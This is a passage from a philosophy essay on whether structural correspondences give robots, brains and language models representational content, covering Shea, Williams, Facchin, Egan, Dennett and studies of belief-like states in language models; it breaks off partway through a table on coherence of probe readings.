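But success with the red balls also depends on their layout. If someone moved a few of them into a side street, the walker would go wrong. The trail matches the route perfectly because the balls lie along it, but the walker can't use the trail away from the route, for instance to plan the trip at home. So the example seems to support decoupling at least as much as correspondence.

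Artiga has a similar worry about the whole approach. Philosophers make the definition of structural representation stricter by adding conditions, such as requiring that the system can use the structure offline, when its surroundings aren't driving it. Artiga suspects that the cases that meet these stricter definitions are impressive because of the added conditions.

### Success with a history

Shea's account puts fewer conditions on how the mechanism works and more on its history. A system has what he calls a *task function* when it produces some outcome robustly and a stabilising process explains why it does. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the system going. The system's states get their content from whichever of their relations to the world explains how the system achieves that outcome.

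Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, and this behaviour persisted because enough of those things were flies that the frogs could eat. On this view the frog's task is to catch food, so a frog that swallows a flying pellet has failed, even though it behaved as frogs normally do. The same reasoning excludes accidental correspondences. Patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids don't help explain why frogs get fed.

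Shea does not require decoupling. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that Shea's account therefore includes systems too simple to have real representations, which should at least involve a model that works offline. Shea answered that the objection confuses how to tell that a system has representations with what makes it have them. He compared this to general relativity, which holds for both the orbit of Mercury and the flight of a cannonball, though physicists need it only for the orbit. Similarly, a simple system may have representations that nobody needs to explain what it does. The comparison is fair only if simple and sophisticated systems share the important feature, and Krakauer's objection was that they don't.

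If engineers trained the corridor robot by rewarding it for stopping near the right door, then on Shea's account its values have content about where the doors are. They still aren't a structural representation, because the robot uses one value per trip and never compares two. An engineer could replace the four values with 7, 2, 5 and 9, which don't follow the order of the doors, and give the motor stage a list of how far to drive for each. Every trip would go as before. Shea allows that states which vary with some quantity can have content, but here the relations between the values don't represent anything.

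A small change makes the relations matter. Suppose the robot can start from any door and drives the difference between the two values.

| Trip | Actual distance (m) | Driven when D is 3.2 | Driven when D is 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1.1 (success) | 1.1 (success) |
| A to C | 2 | 1.9 (success) | 1.9 (success) |
| A to D | 3 | 3.2 (miss) | 3.0 (success) |
| B to C | 1 | 0.8 (miss) | 0.8 (miss) |
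| B to D | 2 | 2.1 (success) | 1.9 (success) |
| C to D | 1 | 1.3 (miss) | 1.1 (success) |

Correcting one value raises the number of successful trips from three to five, because the differences between the values now match the distances better. This robot exploits a relation among its states, so scrambling the values would ruin its navigation unless the engineer also changed how it compares them.

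The distinction helps with an objection from critics such as Facchin, who say that simple detectors already meet the definition of a structural representation. Artiga's example is a cell in a cricket's ear that fires when a bat is near. Firing and not firing correspond to ultrasound and no ultrasound, and the cricket relies on this to escape. But suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when on as when off, and a drug raises this to 100 times. As long as the cell still switches on at the right moments, the cricket escapes as often as before, so it isn't using the relation between the two rates.

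### Planning a route in the rat's brain

The favourite biological example is the rat's hippocampus. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells there, now called place cells, that each fire mostly when the rat is in one particular part of its surroundings. By themselves, these cells only register where the rat is. They aren't laid out like a map, since neighbouring cells are no more likely than distant ones to fire for neighbouring places.

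The cells' activity is map-like because cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, even when the rat is resting. Shortly before a rat sets off, the cells for places along its coming route often fire in the order the rat will pass those places. If the rat's brain runs through several such sequences and picks the shortest, it exploits the correspondence between how readily cells activate each other and how near their places are. On Shea's account, the co-activation then represents nearness. If two cells activated each other strongly although a long wall separated their places, the rat would choose a bad route because its brain misrepresented those places as near.

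It is less certain that rats plan like this than the example's popularity suggests. Camp distinguished three ways in which place cells could work. The brain could keep a list of pairs of places that the rat has moved between, which would be more like a set of short sentences than a map. It could run chains of co-activation and compare their lengths. Or activity could spread through the whole network of cells at once, so that each place is related to all the others. Shea agrees that much of the evidence he cited fits the list of pairs. He also agrees that the chains would be structural representations, and that only the spreading network would deserve the name "cognitive map". He accepts that the evidence linking these sequences to rats' behaviour is not yet conclusive, though he thinks newer work in humans points to such a link.

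So even in the best-studied case, finding a correspondence was much easier than showing that anything uses it. Interpretability researchers can intervene on every unit of a network, which nobody can do in a rat's brain. But they face a difficulty that researchers studying rats don't, because rats live among the places they are supposed to represent.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this difficulty in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It doesn't understand English, but it is very good at finding patterns and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never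 connected the word "coconut" with coconuts, so intuitively it can't represent them. Bender and Koller think that language models trained on text are in the same position.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) observes that the octopus argument is most persuasive if content needs a causal or informational link to what it is about. The word "coconut" is indirectly linked to coconuts, since people write it partly because of them, but the link is weak because people also write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary. Some researchers have therefore turned to structure, which the octopus could perhaps learn without leaving the sea. Language models contain structures that correspond, to some degree, to relations among colours, places and dates.

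Williams doesn't think this answers Bender and Koller yet, because the structure of text partly mirrors the structure of the world. If people tend to use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar contexts because the colours are similar, then a network that captured only how people use the words would also mirror the colours as a side effect. Williams therefore asks whether the model exploits the correspondence with word use or the one with the colours, and follows Shea in dividing this into two questions. The *causal sensitivity* question is whether later processing responds to the relation inside the network. The *success relevance* question is whether the model does well because that relation matches the particular thing in the world.

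### Adding the capital

For causal sensitivity, Williams relies on a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models a prompt stating that the capital of France is Paris and asking for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the models added a vector to the current activation vector, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

The researchers then took the vector from the Polish case and added it elsewhere. Where a model was about to produce "China", adding the vector pushed it towards "Beijing", and with "Somalia" it pushed towards "Mogadishu". In symbols, if h(x) is the activation vector that would lead to the word x, and o is the added vector, then roughly

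h(China) + o ≈ h(Beijing) and h(Somalia) + o ≈ h(Mogadishu).

The results did not always match these equations. The model's answer often stayed the same but the capital rose in its ranking of possible next words, and in 37% of cases the intervention had no effect. Other tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense, had a lower failure rate.

This is good evidence that the models use the vector o, but weaker evidence that they use a *relation between* points, which a structural representation requires. A model might work out the step from France to Paris from the prompt and take the same step from Poland, much as the second robot subtracts one value from another. Or it might have a stored routine for getting from any country to its capital, in which case the regular spacing of countries and capitals would result from the routine and the model wouldn't use it. Williams describes the first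 possibility as somewhat speculative. He thinks researchers need to settle the matter separately for each kind of relation, since a model that uses differences between vectors may still not use, for example, the distances between them.

### If Kraków became the capital

Success relevance depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, nobody retrains the model, and the news spreads so slowly that most people go on writing "Warsaw". The model hasn't changed, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but as good as before if its task is to predict what people write.

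Williams uses Shea's account to choose between the tasks by looking at what stabilised the model's behaviour, which for a language model is training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to how much probability it gave to the actual next piece, whether or not the text is true. In training on human feedback, people compare answers, often for honesty and helpfulness, and a second network learns their preferences and supplies the reward. Williams concludes that a model with only pretraining has the task of producing likely text, while a model trained on feedback can also have the task of giving true answers.

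An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that 70% of texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and the other 30%, mistakenly, with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" the probability q and "Sydney" the rest, its average penalty in pretraining is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that was 99% sure of the correct answer would have a penalty of about 1.39, so pretraining would make it less sure. Raters who know the answer would push q towards 1.

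But raters can share a mistake. In the weeks after the move to Kraków, most of them would reward "Warsaw", and training on their feedback would be no more sensitive to the error than pretraining is. Facts also affect pretraining, since people wrote "Warsaw" for decades because it was the capital. So in both kinds of training, facts affect the network through what people think and write. But feedback favours the true answer when common usage is wrong and the raters know better, as with Canberra. I think this is enough for a difference in task, though the difference is less sharp than Williams's contrast suggests.

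### Which match does the work

A model's task doesn't by itself determine the content of its structures. A pretrained model could represent countries' real capitals as a step towards producing likely text. To continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then replace it with a wrong one. Another pretrained model might produce the same text using only patterns in how people combine words like "Poland" and "Warsaw".

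Williams proposes an experiment to tell these apart. "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a layer's geometry to match either the real capitals or the word pairings more closely, and see which change improves performance more. For a pretrained model, better performance means more probable text, and for a model trained on feedback it means more accurate answers.

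In the closest study Williams found, Chen and colleagues (2023) shifted models' activations away from the correct coordinates of cities, and the models became worse at naming the cities' countries. Williams points out that the researchers scored pretrained models on geographical truth, which on his account isn't the models' task, and that they didn't test for a rival correspondence between the activations and patterns in text. He concludes that being confined to text doesn't in principle prevent a model from having content about the world. Experiments like the one he describes would be needed to find out whether any particular model has such content.

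### Checked answers and tools

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The program might compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run the model's code against tests. Williams's paper doesn't discuss this kind of training, but his reasoning extends to it. A wrong answer gets no reward even if it is common, so the training stabilises correct answers rather than likely ones.

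How closely this ties the model to the world depends on the checker. An answer key for geography is another text, and if nobody updates it after the move to Kraków, it will keep rewarding "Warsaw". When the checker runs a program, the reward depends on what the program actually does. If the success of a model trained this way depends on internal structure that mirrors how programs behave, the model has a reasonable claim to content about that behaviour, though not about coconuts.

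Models that act through tools weaken the octopus objection further. When a model deletes a file and then lists the folder, the list is still text, but it lacks the file's name because the file is gone. The octopus had no such link to the coconuts. Williams treats acting systems as a separate case. He mentions SayCan, a language model in a robot that can find a sponge and wipe up a spilled drink, and regards a model that acts in a web browser as an intermediate case.

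Tools also provide the error detection that Gładziejewski wanted, since a failed command returns an error message. But on Shea's account, giving a finished model a tool such as a browser does not change the content of its existing states, because they were shaped by training to predict text or please raters. Their content changes only if success with the tool then stabilises the model's behaviour, for instance through further training. So the text-only objection still applies to many of the structures inside a model that uses tools, though no longer to the whole system.

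### Whether this kind of correctness is truth

Gładziejewski writes "true or accurate" without choosing between them, and his car example shows why he doesn't have to. Suppose the car is 2 metres wide and the track is 3 metres wide. If the groove steers the car along a certain line, the car gets through any track whose middle stays within half a metre of that line. The groove therefore picks out a set of possible tracks with a precise boundary, which Cummins said a picture couldn't supply. The groove resembles the track by degrees, but on each drive it either resembles the track closely enough or it doesn't.

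The edge depends on the groove, the car and the track together. The same groove would suit more tracks if the car were 1 metre wide. On the exploitation view, a structure has content only as part of a system with a task, which will seem odd to someone who thinks of content as a property of the groove alone.

The same goes for what the robot's numbers mean. If its wheels had always slipped by 6%, training would have settled on values of about 1.06, 2.13 and 3.19 for B, C and D. A value of 3.2 would be very accurate for a door 3 metres away, so an engineer who read it as "3.2 metres" would be wrong to call it false.

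This gives a state modest truth conditions. The state is correct if the world is as it would have to be for the exploited match to hold closely enough. It doesn't follow that the state is a belief, or that it joins a subject to a predicate. The offset from countries to capitals can stand only for the relation between a country and its capital, so it lacks the generality of predication. Shea leaves beliefs and desires out of his theory and says he is unsure whether it extends to them.

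A harder consequence is that a state's content can depend on how the model was trained. Imagine two language models with exactly the same weights, one from pretraining alone and the other from training that rewarded true answers. They respond identically to every prompt. Yet if Poland moved its capital, a state in one model might become false while the matching state in the other remained correct. Shea and Williams can accept this, since a forged banknote can also be identical to a real one. But the difference in content would have no effect on what either model did from then on, so a sceptic will ask what purpose the content serves.

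## The view that guiding structure needs no content

A sceptic about content can accept nearly everything in the exploitation view, including that the corridor robot's trips succeed because its values match the doors. But the sceptic thinks this explanation is complete without mentioning content.

Sceptics often appeal to robots. *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it* (Neumann, 2023) mentions Herbert, one of Rodney Brooks's robots, which collected empty soda cans from offices without any inner representation of the world. Herbert shows that fairly complex behaviour doesn't require an inner map. But sceptics about neural networks need to show that a robot which has a map and relies on it still lacks content, and Herbert doesn't show that.

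### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a claim of this kind in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2012). Enactivists explain cognition mainly through the way organisms interact with their surroundings. Hutto and Myin go further than most and deny that basic forms of cognition have to involve content. Their main argument is the *hard problem of content*, which a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as the challenge of accounting for truth, reference and accuracy in terms acceptable to natural science. Hutto and Myin argue that no existing theory meets this challenge.

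Correlation alone can't account for error, since smoke without fire is an exception to a regularity rather than a mistake. Resemblance alone can't either. The robot's values of 0.0, 1.1, 1.9 and 3.2 match the actual corridor imperfectly, but they perfectly match an imaginary corridor with doors at exactly those distances. The value 3.2 is an error only if the values are supposed to match the actual corridor, and resemblance doesn't determine which corridor they are supposed to match.

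Shea derives the standard for truth and falsity from the system's task. Hutto and Myin accept that natural selection can give part of an organism a job, but deny that failing at a job amounts to being false. A heart that beats irregularly is working badly, but it isn't wrong about anything. A defender of content can answer that the robot differs from the heart because it uses a different value for each door, and each trip succeeds or fails depending on where that door is. This is more than a correlation, but the two sides disagree about whether it is enough to make the values true or false.

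Hutto and Myin accept that people have thoughts with content, but they trace this content to public language and the practices around it. Language models are an awkward case for them because the models are trained on public language and produce sentences that readers judge true or false. But a true output sentence doesn't show that the activation vectors that produced it are also true.

### Similarity as a resource

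Structural similarity may be useful even if it has no content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, agree that systems often use similarities between things to perform cognitive tasks. They argue that radical enactivists can accept this, including for structures in the brain. But Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reject the claim that these structures are representations. They see one problem in explaining where the content would come from, and a separate one in explaining how a similarity without content could work *as a representation* in guiding behaviour.

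Cummins's toy car shows the appeal of this view. An engineer who knows the shapes of the groove and the track can predict which grooves will get the car through and where the car will hit the wall with any other groove. Telling her that the groove represents the track would not help her predict anything more.

It also means the test for exploitation can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect more successful trips if someone improves the match between the robot's values and the doors. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that changing the similarity changes the content, so the content has effects of its own. A sceptic will reply that "content" here is just another name for the similarity.

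### The job description challenge

William Ramsey complains that scientists overuse the word "representation", and he proposes a test called the *job description challenge*. To pass it, a theory must explain what a state does in a system and why that role counts as representing. *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (Facchin, 2021) points out that explaining this role is different from assigning the state a content. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin later distinguished the question of why a state has one content rather than another from the question of why it has any content at all.

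The firing pin of a gun shows why the second question matters. If the pin is touching the cartridge, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin because of this link. The pin therefore has the function of indicating the trigger's position. On Fred Dretske's theory, that is enough to give it content. But the pin only passes on a movement, and nobody thinks a gun contains representations. Philosophers call states that merely respond to some condition in this way *receptors*. A unit in a neural network that fires mostly for one feature of the input seems to be a receptor too.

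Ramsey thinks map-like states pass his test. Facchin disagrees, because he thinks receptors can meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. In his invented example, a smoke detector on a ceiling must also warn people about heavy fumes, which stay near the floor where it can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which charges during a fire and keeps the alarm ringing for a while afterwards. A longer fire produces both more charge and more fumes, so the charge matches the amount of fumes without any contact between them. The engineer also adds a timer, which switches the alarm off if a heat sensor detects no rise in temperature, so the system can correct a false alarm. The capacitor now meets the conditions for resemblance, guidance, decoupling and error detection. Yet it works just like a battery, and adding the timer didn't change how it works.

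This is a good argument against the idea that decoupling and error detection turn a state into a representation, but it is less convincing about structure. Facchin recognises that a detector can work even if the relations among its states are scrambled, provided each state still triggers the right response. He therefore appeals to order in time, since the detector fails if its states don't follow one another as the outside conditions do. But it fails because each state has to be right when it occurs. The detector never compares an earlier charge with a later one, whereas the second corridor robot, which can start from any door, does compare two values. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin (2024) says he is inclined to deny that receptors are structural representations.

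He has a better reply to the claim that a state must be a representation if its accuracy affects success. The less closely a firing pin's position follows the trigger's, the more the gun fires at random. So accuracy, in this thin sense, also affects how well a gun works.

### Looking for maps in the brain

Many defenders of structural representations say that these are physical parts of the brain's machinery. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin argues that if so, scientists should be able to observe them, and he thinks nobody has.

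The most familiar candidate is the strip of cortex that processes touch, where the order of the areas roughly follows the layout of the body. Facchin argues that the brain doesn't use this resemblance. A neuron's contribution depends on its inputs and connections, so moving it without changing these should not affect behaviour. In an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, rats wore infrared sensors wired to this area, with the layout scrambled for some of them. Rats with an orderly layout learned faster, but all eventually did well. Facchin admits that the rewiring also changed which sensors the neurons received input from, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of layout.

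This objection does not apply to the rat's place cells, because how readily they activate each other does affect later processing. Facchin objects instead that the cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. A map would still be a map if one dot stood for both Paris and Rome, but not if nearly every dot stood for several places.

Single units in artificial networks can be just as mixed, but interpretability researchers often look for directions, which combine many units. A direction may track one thing even if none of its units does. Facchin allows that neuroscientists might one day find groupings of neurons that meet his conditions. His objection, though strong against maps made of single cells, is therefore much weaker against maps made of directions.

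Churchland's activation spaces raise another problem. A brain region can be in only one state at a time, so the points in its activation space never exist together. Facchin concludes that the space is an abstract set of possible states, which can't be a working part of anything. The second corridor robot suggests a partial answer. It never holds all four values of its map at once, but to drive from B to D it needs two of them, and the difference between those two affects its wheels. The relation it uses on a given trip is therefore physically present.

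### A robot that predicts its own sensors

Predictive processing is the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input and try to reduce the errors in their predictions. Many philosophers think this requires an inner model that represents the world. In *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, Facchin tests the case for such representations on a small robot "brain", built by Bovet, that uses predictive processing.

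The network has one part for each sense and one for the motors. Each part contains five groups of units.

| Group | What its activity reflects |
|---|---|
| Current state | What the sensor or motor is doing now |
| Delayed state | What it was doing a moment ago |
| Change | The difference between those two |
| Prediction | What the other parts lead this one to expect |
| Error | The difference between the current state and the prediction |

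The errors in each part feed the predictions in all the others, and only these links learn. If a change in one sense tends to occur together with a certain state in another, the link for that pairing grows stronger. Roughly,

Δw = η s c,

where w is the strength of the link, s and c are the activities of the units for the change and the state, and η sets the speed of learning. For example, the camera image usually expands when the wheels are driving forward, so the network comes to expect the two together. The motor part's prediction controls the wheels directly. The robot therefore moves when there is an error to reduce, and it moves in ways that make its predictions come true.

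Bovet tested the network in a robot that had to approach a light, much as a female cricket approaches a singing male. During training, the robot's battery level rose each time it reached the light. Bovet then raised the battery level that the network predicted. The resulting error spread to the other parts of the network, and the robot headed for the light. He also added noise that made the robot swerve. It still reached the light smoothly when the link between the motors and vision was intact. When he cut that link, the robot couldn't predict how each swerve would shift the camera image. The unexpected shift triggered a reflex that turned it back, so it zigzagged and often failed to arrive.

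Facchin argues that nothing in the robot's network is a representation, even of where the source is or how the robot's movements change what it sees. For the sake of argument, he accepts his opponents' theory that a representation must correspond to something definite in the outside world and that the system must exploit this correspondence. The activity patterns may correspond to many things outside, but a correspondence can be exploited only in performing a task, and Bovet designed the groups only to reflect or predict the states of sensors and motors. Bovet also said that his robots had no purpose. Their learning involves no feedback about success, so it doesn't give them a task either. The links don't qualify because each one helps to store many lessons at once and so doesn't correspond to one particular thing.

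The argument about tasks relies heavily on what Bovet said about his robots. If he had said they were for finding the source, their activity could apparently have gained content about the source without any change to the machine. The robots may also have had a task that didn't depend on his intentions, because reaching the source raised the battery level, and Shea allows a system to acquire a task from outcomes that help keep it going. Developers train most modern networks on errors or rewards, so the argument about tasks doesn't apply to them. The argument about links still applies, since the weights of a large network also store many things at once. But it counts only against the weights having content, and interpretability researchers mostly decode activations.

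### Content as a gloss or a stance

Other philosophers still speak of content but treat it as less of a fact about the machine. Frances Egan starts from the mathematics a system carries out. If a network subtracts a predicted signal from an actual one, its states stand for the numbers x, y and x − y, which is their *mathematical content*. On her view, any further content, such as that x stands for the brightness of a wall, is a gloss that theorists add to explain how the calculation helps with a task. Facchin notes that Egan doesn't think this further content can be explained in naturalistic terms.

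On this view, a robot that subtracts 1.1 from 3.2 and drives the resulting distance computes 2.1, and describing the numbers as positions of doors is a gloss on that computation. If someone moved the robot to a warehouse, the same subtraction might deserve a gloss about shelves. Likewise, if a probe found a direction in a language model that varies with the longitude of cities, the mathematical description would cover how the model transforms the vector, and "longitude" would be a label that helps people understand why the transformation is useful. The value for Warsaw could be false under that label, but no further fact about the model would make the label correct.

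A realist will ask why some glosses work much better than others. For example, "positions of doors" helps to predict where the robot will miss, but "reigns of kings" doesn't. Egan can reply that this depends on how the state matches the doors and on the interests of the person explaining the robot. She would then accept the same facts as the exploitation view, but apply the word "content" to the explanation rather than to the state.

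Daniel Dennett attributes beliefs to a system as a whole. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. For Dennett, the main reason to attribute beliefs to a system is that these predictions succeed and would be hard to make in a simpler way. The beliefs need not correspond to particular inner states. A decoded longitude feature might help explain how a model answers questions about Warsaw, but whether the model believes that Warsaw is in Poland would depend on the pattern of its behaviour.

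Bielecka and Miłkowski point out in *Representationalism and Rationality* that this view has difficulty with mistakes. Someone taking the stance normally attributes true beliefs, and Dennett admitted that cognitive mistakes leave an "uninterpretable gap" in the story. He also held that there may be no fact about which false belief to attribute. For instance, when the robot overshoots door D, we could say that it believes D is at 3.2 metres, or that it believes D is at 3.0 metres and has poor control of its wheels.

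More trips can narrow this down. The second robot overshoots D by a different amount from each starting door. Its stored values predict all of these errors and those on trips between the other doors, whereas blaming the wheels would require a different fault for each route. So behaviour can favour one set of beliefs over another. Dennett could accept this and still deny that any belief is located in the number 3.2.

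### What failure at door D shows

Bielecka and Miłkowski use mistakes to argue that representations are real. In their example, a student, Alice, waits at a bus stop, unaware that the bus company cancelled the service the day before. A rational agent who represents her situation well enough chooses means that are likely to work. Waiting at the stop can't work, so Alice is either irrational or misrepresenting her situation. She isn't irrational, so she is misrepresenting it.

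Hutto and Myin can accept this conclusion about Alice because she has a language. They disagree with Bielecka and Miłkowski about simpler cases, such as a dog that digs for a bone its owner has already removed. Bielecka and Miłkowski think the dog misrepresents the situation too. A sceptic can say that a trace left by burying the bone still guides the dog, although the garden has changed. Bielecka and Miłkowski therefore rely more on learning from mistakes. People can learn to hold back a movement in response to signals they never consciously notice, and Bielecka and Miłkowski infer that some mechanism in the brain corrects a misrepresentation of the situation.

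People who hold this view don't count every correction as evidence of content. A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by closing a valve as the engine speeds up, without checking whether anything is accurate. A controller that compares two independent speed indicators, and can therefore detect that one is wrong, comes closer to meeting their requirements for content.

Suppose engineers give the corridor robot a camera that measures its overshoot at door D and a rule that subtracts the overshoot from the stored value. After one trip, the rule lowers the value from 3.2 to 3.0, and the next trip succeeds. But this is little better than the governor, because the rule would lower the value even if slipping wheels had caused the overshoot. So the engineers also add a laser that measures how far the robot has travelled.

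| Stored value (m) | Distance travelled (m) | Overshoot on camera (m) | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | Lower the value to 3.0 |
| 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | Adjust the wheels |

The overshoot is the same in both rows, but the repairs differ because the robot can distinguish a bad stored value from a bad movement. Gładziejewski worried that a system might detect only that an action had failed, but this robot also detects why. In the first row, it is natural to say that the stored value was wrong about where door D is.

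Suppose someone knocks the camera, so that it reads zero when the robot is 0.2 metres past a door. With 3.2 stored for D, the laser reading matches the stored value and the camera reads zero, so the robot misses door D every time without detecting a mismatch. If the stored value is wrong, the error can't consist in a mismatch that the robot detects.

The same case is a problem for the idea, defended by Miłkowski, that anticipation supplies satisfaction conditions. Bickhard similarly ties representation to an agent's ability to recognise when an action doesn't turn out as anticipated. The robot anticipates a camera reading of zero and gets one, so its anticipation is satisfied even though the door isn't there. Anticipation therefore sets a condition on the robot's own sensor readings, much as in Bovet's network, and something else has to connect that condition to the door. The robot's task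 could make that connection, but then 3.2 was already wrong before anyone installed a camera. Hutto and Myin would still say that the robot had failed at its task without containing anything false.

Most trained networks don't have even this much checking. Bielecka and Miłkowski observe that training compares a network's outputs with targets, but the finished network usually stays fixed and doesn't detect discrepancies itself. A language model that runs a program, reads an error message and rewrites the code does respond to failure while in use, though it may only be responding to the text in its input. Suppose instead that a model gets the same error message in two situations and runs further checks in each. It would be better evidence if the model simply tried again where a connection had dropped, but revised an assumption in the other situation.

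## The view that some internal states are belief-like

When a language model gets an error message and drops an assumption, people naturally say it has changed its mind. Some philosophers think this could be literally true, and that researchers could find belief-like states among the model's activations.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the activations of language models have truth conditions, but they leave open whether any of these states are beliefs. They take a condition from each of the leading theories of content and argue that language models meet all of these conditions, without defending a theory of their own.

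### Theories of content applied to language models

Informational theories require a state to carry information about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes decoded from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Fodor also required representations to cause behaviour, and editing the board encoded in the activations changed which moves the network predicted.

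Fodor added that representations must cause behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. As evidence that language models meet this condition, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick told GPT-4 stories about improvised objects and asked, for example, whether a bundle of thick cloth on a stick was a mop. GPT-4's answers depended more on an object's shape and how someone used it than on what its maker had intended. People judge in a similar way, apparently because they have a rough causal model of how tools come to be useful. But Musker and Pavlick saw only GPT-4's answers and were reluctant to conclude that it had such a model inside.

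The evidence for structure comes from Roma Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with examples of how to name the 1's direction. When the examples covered only northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could still name southerly and westerly ones. Finally, to address theories like Shea's, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection. They see no reason why it should matter to content that mutations are random while adjustments in training aren't.

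This is a good case that no leading theory rules out content in language models, but a weaker case that any particular state has content, because the evidence comes from several different models and no one state has passed every test. Much of the evidence concerns concepts, such as directions and colours, which are not true or false by themselves. The Othello board is the best example here, since "there is a black piece on this square" is either true or false.

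### Unstable behaviour

Even a state with truth conditions might not be a belief. Robert Stalnaker holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. On theories that locate beliefs in inner states, those states should also guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat is instability, meaning that a slight change in the wording of a question can change how a language model behaves. If an inner state guides behaviour under one wording but not another, it is doubtful that the state is a belief.

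Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent in a chess session needn't agree with the agent in a poetry session. Or perhaps one model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people while its beliefs stay the same. The second reply could explain almost any answer as an attempt to please, so it is convincing only if someone can find out what the model believes independently of what it says. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein still call the evidence inconclusive. They add that there may be no determinate fact about how our existing concepts of mind apply to systems so unlike us.

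*AI Wellbeing* (2025) is more confident about language agents, which use a language model to plan and act. It surveys theories of belief and desire, from those based only on dispositions to those that require inner representations, and finds that almost all suggest such agents can have beliefs and desires. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which adopts Dennett's view of belief, warns that a change of context easily changes what a model believes. Models also tend to respond to a description of a situation by playing a role.

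More recent evidence suggests that instability is less of a problem in the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including a probability and decisions under various costs and betting odds. They then tried to explain all 16 with one number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, their formula is

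logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A higher z always makes "yes" more likely, but each decision can have its own threshold.

For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some of the answers put the others in the correct order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and were often more reluctant to say "yes" to a bet than to an equivalent decision described in terms of costs.

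Smolin and Wilder also found some support for the idea that conversations are separate agents. They had two models reason about a case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the answer followed.

These results concern single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and Smolin and Wilder say a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that the models have beliefs. They inferred z from the models' outputs without examining activations. Someone who thinks a belief is an inner state will want to know whether anything inside the models corresponds to z.

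### Four requirements for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for that inner state directly. Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but nobody can pay a language model, and it might not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and edit all of its activations. The proposal is to look there for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to compute its output. A candidate counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements.

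*Accuracy* requires the decoded tags to be mostly correct on questions that the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. A candidate passes if a probe labels most of the settled truths in a test set "true" and most of the falsehoods "false". This test excludes some of the most interesting questions, such as whether humans have free will, because researchers have no agreed answer to check against. It also can't distinguish truth from properties that accompany it in the test set, such as being accepted by scientists.

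Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, since a model trained on false text could have reasonable beliefs that were badly wrong. They decided against this because they thought reasonableness was too hard to test and explained a model's success less well than accuracy did.

*Coherence* requires the tags to fit together, at least approximately. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change its tag, and levels of confidence should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "Paris is in France" and 0.5 to "Paris is not in France". Exactly one of these is true, so the two numbers should add up to 1. They add up to 1.3, so the candidate fails the coherence requirement.

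This matters because incoherent readings are less accurate than they could be, whatever the facts are. Subtracting 0.15 from each reading makes the two add up to 1, and the adjusted pair is always closer to the truth than the original pair, measured by squared distance with a true sentence counted as 1 and a false one as 0.

| Readings | Penalty if Paris is in France | Penalty if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
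| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |

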